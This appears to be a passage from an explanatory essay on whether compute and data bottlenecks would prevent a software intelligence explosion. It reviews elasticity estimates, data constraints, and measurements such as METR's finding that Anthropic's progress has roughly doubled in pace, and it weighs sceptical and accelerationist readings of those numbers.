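The elasticity, σ, also affects how high r must be for progress to accelerate without limit on fixed compute. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) work out the conditions. If σ is above 1, an r above 1 is enough. If σ is exactly 1, r multiplied by labour's share of research has to exceed 1, so with equal shares r must be above 2. If σ is below 1, ideas would have to get easier to find as software improves, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible. A large but temporary acceleration is still possible in that case, as the row for −0.1 suggests.

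They then tried to measure σ from the choices of four companies, OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, between 2014 and 2024. They reasoned that a company will buy more compute per employee when wages rise relative to the price of compute, and that the size of this response shows how easily one can replace the other. From 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, they estimated σ at 2.58, which would mean that compute is not a serious obstacle.

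Their second model replaces raw compute as an input with the number of experiments near the size of the largest training runs, which gives a σ of −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

The two models disagree because, relative to wages, compute got much cheaper while near-frontier experiments got more expensive, since training runs grew so fast. Companies devoted more of their budgets to compute as its price fell, as one would expect if compute can replace people. But spending shifted towards experiments even though each one got more expensive, which suggests that companies could not do without them.

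Neither result deserves much confidence. Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research compute, so they assumed that it was always one third of training compute. In the second model, this assumption fixes the number of near-frontier experiments, and they warn that the estimate "could be badly wrong" as a result. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different split for OpenAI in 2024, when 90% of research and development compute went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. Assuming the wrong ratio would matter little if the true ratio was constant, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it was. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

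Sceptics therefore often use estimates from other industries. One for American manufacturing puts ρ at about −0.4, which would limit the speed-up to about six times. Davidson argues in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that ρ for AI research is probably between −0.2 and 0.

Some of the arguments for this are weak. Davidson points out that the industrial estimates come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied about twofold, while automation would change it by orders of magnitude. That is a good reason to distrust the estimates, but it does not favour a higher ρ over a lower one. Davidson also considers a maximum speed-up below ten implausible and infers a range for ρ from that. But Davidson and the sceptic disagree about the maximum speed-up itself, so an intuition about it can't resolve their disagreement.

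A better argument is that research methods can change. Over long periods, economies seem to replace capital with labour more easily than short-run estimates imply, perhaps because firms invent new ways of working. Davidson suggests that automated researchers could reorganise their work within days or weeks by running smaller experiments, designing them better and stopping failures early. This is believable for planning and coding, but less so for learning which small experiments predict large-scale results, since that presumably requires some large experiments.

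Davidson also argues that the scarce input is experiments, and that more efficient algorithms let a laboratory run more of them on the same chips. A sceptic can reply that only near-frontier experiments count, and that better algorithms do not allow more of these because the frontier moves up by the same factor. Davidson answers that over the previous ten years, training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run fell, yet algorithmic progress did not slow down.

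This is strong evidence against a σ near zero, which would have made progress fall along with the number of experiments. It is weaker evidence for a ρ above −0.2, because the number of AI researchers grew enormously in the same decade. The added researchers may have made up for the missing experiments in a way that could not continue if the number of experiments fell by another factor of a thousand.

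Davidson's overall estimate allows for this. Forethought gives a 10–40% chance that software improvements raise effective training compute (physical compute multiplied by software efficiency) 100,000-fold within a year, without more hardware. At recent rates, that is about five years of progress, which falls between the two thresholds in the later forecast by Davidson and Houlden. That forecast sets ρ to 0, so it has no ceiling of this kind.

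Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concedes that progress might be half as fast with training compute held constant, if many algorithmic advances work only at larger scales. That would halve r and "could very plausibly block a software intelligence explosion". The estimated efficiency gains of 1.5 times a year at small scale and 2.5 times at the largest scale suggest an effect of about this size. Davidson and Houlden had already made a similar adjustment, cutting r from 3 to 1.7. The estimates by Ho and Whitfill include no such adjustment, and halving them would put every central value below 1.

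### Data from outside the laboratory

Chollet argued in 2017 that improving a brain achieves little without a suitable environment to learn from. The nearest modern equivalent is an argument about training data. Language models learned mostly from text that people wrote. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that internet data will grow too slowly to sustain even the current rate of progress after 2028.

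Forethought replies that software progress means getting the same capability from less compute and less data, so an explosion would not depend on ever more text. It still expects data to slow an explosion, for two reasons. First, companies have so far improved their data largely by drawing on human skill. They filter out bad text, pay experts for worked examples and build practice tasks from software that people wrote. Second, once AI systems are better than the best people, they will have to create examples better than any they have seen.

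The other reason is that a newly invented technique has no tutorials, forum answers or code for models to learn from. Today's models can work with the transformer because they were trained on millions of these. Automated researchers might therefore be worse than humans at using their own discoveries until they had generated enough such material.

Forethought would be surprised if all this made an intelligence explosion take more than twice as long, and does not expect it to prevent acceleration. The slowdown is proportionally about the same at every stage, so if each step takes 50% longer, each is still shorter than the one before.

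That holds if the delay is proportional to the length of the step, but not if it is a fixed number of months. In the example from Chan and colleagues, the first three doublings take 4.5, 3.4 and 2.6 months. Making each 50% longer gives 6.8, 5.1 and 3.9 months, and they still shrink by 24% each time. If every doubling instead has to wait two months for new data, the first three take 6.5, 5.4 and 4.6 months, and none can take less than two. Progress would then level off at a little more than twice today's speed instead of exploding.

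Data that AI systems can generate and check inside a data centre, such as code, should cause proportional delays, because faster systems produce it faster. The strongest objection is that much of the necessary data can't be produced this way. Tom Reed, a former researcher at the AI policy institute GovAI, told Transformer that AI research involves many skills that people learn only from experience, such as judging which experiments are worthwhile, coordinating dozens of projects and running huge computing clusters. Much of this knowledge exists only in people's heads or depends on studies that nobody has done yet. A more efficient learning algorithm can't help with data that doesn't exist. Reed expects collecting it to take months or years, including failed first attempts.

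People who produce training data report similar limits. Peter McIntyre, whose company builds practice environments for AI developers, told the publication Transformer that the work depends heavily on scarce human experts and that rushing it only produces "slop".

This is a good reason to expect full automation to arrive later, and Forethought agrees that data shortages might delay it significantly. It is less clearly a reason to doubt an explosion afterwards. Reed doubts that even very good automated researchers would be much good at inventing new paradigms. But if people were still better at that, research would not yet be fully automated. Once it is, the AI systems already have the skills Reed lists, and a company can record everything they do.

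Fixed delays are more likely where AI systems have to learn from something outside the data centre. Reed's example is chipmaking. He suspects that even if every employee of the manufacturer TSMC wore a camera and narrated their work, an AI system would need months of recordings just to begin. Forethought answers that a good learning algorithm transfers between domains even when the skills do not. The method behind AlphaZero, for example, was used to master both chess and Go. A better algorithm would reduce the number of recordings a system needs, but the factory would not run any faster. Such delays would therefore slow hardware improvement and the spread of AI into other work more than they would slow software research.

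## How far automated research has sped up AI companies

No company has fully automated AI research yet. Companies can measure how much of the work AI does today and whether their progress has sped up. These measurements can't settle a claim about full automation, but they give some idea of how far away it is and how much the remaining human steps slow research now.

### How much of the work AI does

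Before Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025, Claude models wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code added to the company's codebase. Anthropic reports that they wrote more than 80% by May 2026. Chan and colleagues cite a stricter measure from Anthropic, the share of research and development work that AI completes with only high-level human supervision. That share rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

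EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimates of how often its agents finish research tasks without human help. In October 2026, the agents completed an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours, up from 13%. The kind of work made a bigger difference than its length. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks monitoring training runs but only 25% of tasks writing the code that serves models to users.

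These percentages don't measure how much AI has sped up the work. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, Amdahl's law would give a speed-up of only 1/0.74, or about 1.35 times. The speed-up would be 5 times if AI did 80% of the work and 100 times if it did 99%, so most of the gain comes from automating the last few per cent. This calculation leaves out the help AI gives people with their remaining work and the time they spend instructing agents and checking the results.

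Counting code is even less reliable. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, which the company calls "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. Kwa (2026), a researcher at the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, argues that under standard economic assumptions the increase still implies that researchers' output more than doubled, but his estimate assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Making code easier to write also encourages people to take on less valuable work. In April 2026 Claude made over 800 fixes that an engineer thought would have taken a person four years, but Anthropic presents this as work that nobody would otherwise have done, so it didn't save the company four years.

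A poll of 130 Anthropic research staff in March 2026 avoided this problem by asking only about projects they would have worked on anyway. The median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview, then the company's newest model, as without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

### Tests of research ability

Anthropic asks each new model to speed up a program that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. The task is a favourable case for AI because someone else has set the goal and a computer can score every attempt immediately.

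The company also gave a team of agents an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Performance was measured by how much of the gap was closed between the weak supervisor and the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute, and designed every experiment themselves. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result also did not transfer cleanly to full-size models, which is a reason to doubt that small experiments can replace large ones.

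To test models' judgement, Anthropic found 129 moments in real research sessions where a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction. It showed various models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude model, which could see how the session had ended, compared their answers with the researcher's choice. The best model of November 2025 won 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026. Since Anthropic picked moments when people had chosen badly, 64% doesn't mean that the model has better judgement than its researchers. The improvement between models is more informative, though it would be more convincing if the judge were not also Claude.

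AI does worse at debugging than at optimisation. Cunningham and colleagues report that recent models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours on an optimisation problem, but solve few complex debugging problems. Chan and colleagues add that OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

### METR's measurement of Anthropic

The best evidence on the overall pace is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews, and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. They measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into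 one scale.

Since October 2025, scores on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). At that rate, Anthropic makes roughly as much progress in one year as it previously made in two. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of it. On the simplest reading, AI accounts for about 0.7 of the additional 0.9, so AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the earlier one.

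METR would not be surprised if the true speed-up were closer to 1.3× or 3×. Other reasonable analyses of the scores give estimates from 1.1× to 2.9×, and including other developers' models gives 1.4×. The benchmarks cover well-specified tasks, and the newest models are close to the maximum score on many of them. It is also somewhat uncertain whether the pace changed lastingly or jumped once. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos, but argues that Anthropic's unreleased models rule this out.

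The biggest weakness is that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. Readers can't check the 80%, because the reasons for it are among the redactions. Anthropic's own figures support a speed-up of about this size. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in August Anthropic told the public that AI had not yet sped up its research "by a factor of 2", while METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in the private version of the same report. The result was also higher than some well-informed people expected. Mowshowitz notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year.

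### How close the loop is to sustaining itself

A doubled pace does not show that progress will keep accelerating. Cunningham and colleagues call an acceleration self-sustaining if AI progress would continue to speed up even with no further growth in human labour or compute. Their condition is

r × u × 6.5 > 1

Here u is the proportional increase in research effort from a model that scores one point higher on the Epoch index. The 6.5 is the number of points models gain when algorithmic efficiency improves by a factor of 2.7 (one unit on a natural log scale). If r is 1, u has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to the newer model made its research more than about 15% more productive.

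Cunningham and colleagues estimate u by starting with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out alongside Claude Code in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly found any productivity gain from AI. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more. If researchers' output quadrupled in the meantime, as the staff poll suggests, u is ln 4 / 16, or about 9% per point. This estimate is probably too high, because people overestimate such gains and because human labour is only one input to research.

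That puts current systems below the threshold, but the threshold falls as r rises. At an r of 2.1, which follows from the highest efficiency estimate Cunningham and colleagues list, the threshold is about 7%, so the loop would already sustain itself. At an r of 0.8, it is about 19%. The 9% is also an average since early 2025, and Cunningham and colleagues think the return has been increasing. In a short commentary on the paper, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham of METR (2026) call the effect of better models on algorithmic progress the most uncertain link and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

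Feedback below the threshold still speeds up progress, but by a limited amount. With u at 9% and r at 1, a 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency raises research effort by 0.59%, which eventually brings another 0.59% gain in efficiency, then 0.34%, and so on. The total approaches 2.4%, so software progress levels off at about 2.4 times its pace without AI. If software accounts for half of overall progress, the overall pace is then about 1.7 times as fast.

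This happens to equal the part of the speed-up that METR credits to AI. The inputs are too rough for the match to confirm anything, and the calculation leaves out the boost that AI researchers get from growing training compute. But the result means Anthropic's progress could have nearly doubled in speed without a self-sustaining loop.

### Which steps still wait for people

According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026), people at the company still set research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. METR found that AI at Anthropic could not yet produce major advances in the core areas of model training on its own, although some researchers there saw "signs of life".

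Reviewing code is another human step, and Anthropic expects it to become the bottleneck if people can't read code as fast as Claude writes it. The company has already handed some of this work to an automated reviewer, which checks every proposed change. When Anthropic tested the reviewer on past changes, it found that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on its claude.ai website.

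A sceptic can argue that choosing problems is the most important part of research. Anthropic replies that ideas as important as the transformer arrive years apart, and that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. This reasonably explains why AI already helps so much, but it is a less convincing reason to think judgement unimportant, because a laboratory with limited compute also has to choose which of thousands of small improvements to test.

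### The sceptics' reading

Nathan Lambert predicted near-linear progress in Interconnects in March 2026, and METR's result counts against the strongest version of that prediction. The Epoch index rises roughly in a straight line when effective compute grows exponentially, so even the old pace was exponential in that sense, and the new one is faster. But a shift from one straight line to a steeper one would also produce a single increase in slope.

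There is plenty of evidence of friction. OpenAI warns that overall progress probably won't keep up with its measures of code and experiments, because research has many potential bottlenecks. Spending on agents has grown much faster than progress. A chart that Willison (2026) reproduces from OpenAI's September report shows the median researcher's daily use of AI rising from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August. This fits Ramez Naam's argument from diminishing returns, made the same month. But comparing growth in spending with growth in progress is misleading, since any growth from almost nothing looks enormous. Mowshowitz reports that METR saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted its analysis of bottlenecks too.

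Cunningham and colleagues describe how a real acceleration could still be short-lived. Suppose training depends on two algorithms that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. However efficient that one becomes, the total compute needed can fall by at most half. Progress would speed up, then slow down until AI could improve the other algorithm too. They expect AI to help most where results are easy to verify, such as making existing code run faster, and less with designing new model architectures. Anthropic's 52-fold result is in the easy-to-verify category.

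### Why the same speed-up fits both sides

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculates how much faster researchers must have become if AI has doubled the overall pace of progress. Training compute hasn't sped up, so software progress must be two to three times as fast. If labour and compute for experiments matter equally in finding better algorithms, labour must speed up by the square of that, or four to nine times. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so she puts today's figure at perhaps ten. Anthropic staff informally report about twelve. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

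If AI has made researchers ten times faster and progress only twice as fast, Chollet could fairly say that bottlenecks have absorbed most of the gain. Under Amdahl's law, these numbers imply that 44% of the process still runs at its old speed. Cotra's assumptions fit the same numbers without any fixed share of the process staying at its old speed, because under them additional labour can always make up for some of the missing compute. The table extends both readings, counting software as half of overall progress and ignoring the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

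| Speed-up of researchers | Overall speed-up if 44% of the process is fixed | Overall speed-up on Cotra's assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| 100 times | 2.2 | 5.5 |
| 1,000 times | 2.2 | 16 |
| unlimited | 2.25 | no limit |

The two readings are almost indistinguishable today but differ by a factor of seven when researchers are 1,000 times faster. In her subtitle, Cotra mentions superintelligence within a year as the naive extrapolation if the acceleration compounds. Her own argument is a reason for caution, because AI has to boost labour by ever more just to keep progress at its new pace.

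Even if 44% is right, full automation could raise the limit, because some of that share may be people choosing experiments and checking results. If half of it is, and AI does that half almost instantly, the limit doubles to 4.5. If all of it is waiting for training runs and experiments, full automation wouldn't raise the limit. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies could find out by giving research teams randomly varied amounts of labour and compute. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.
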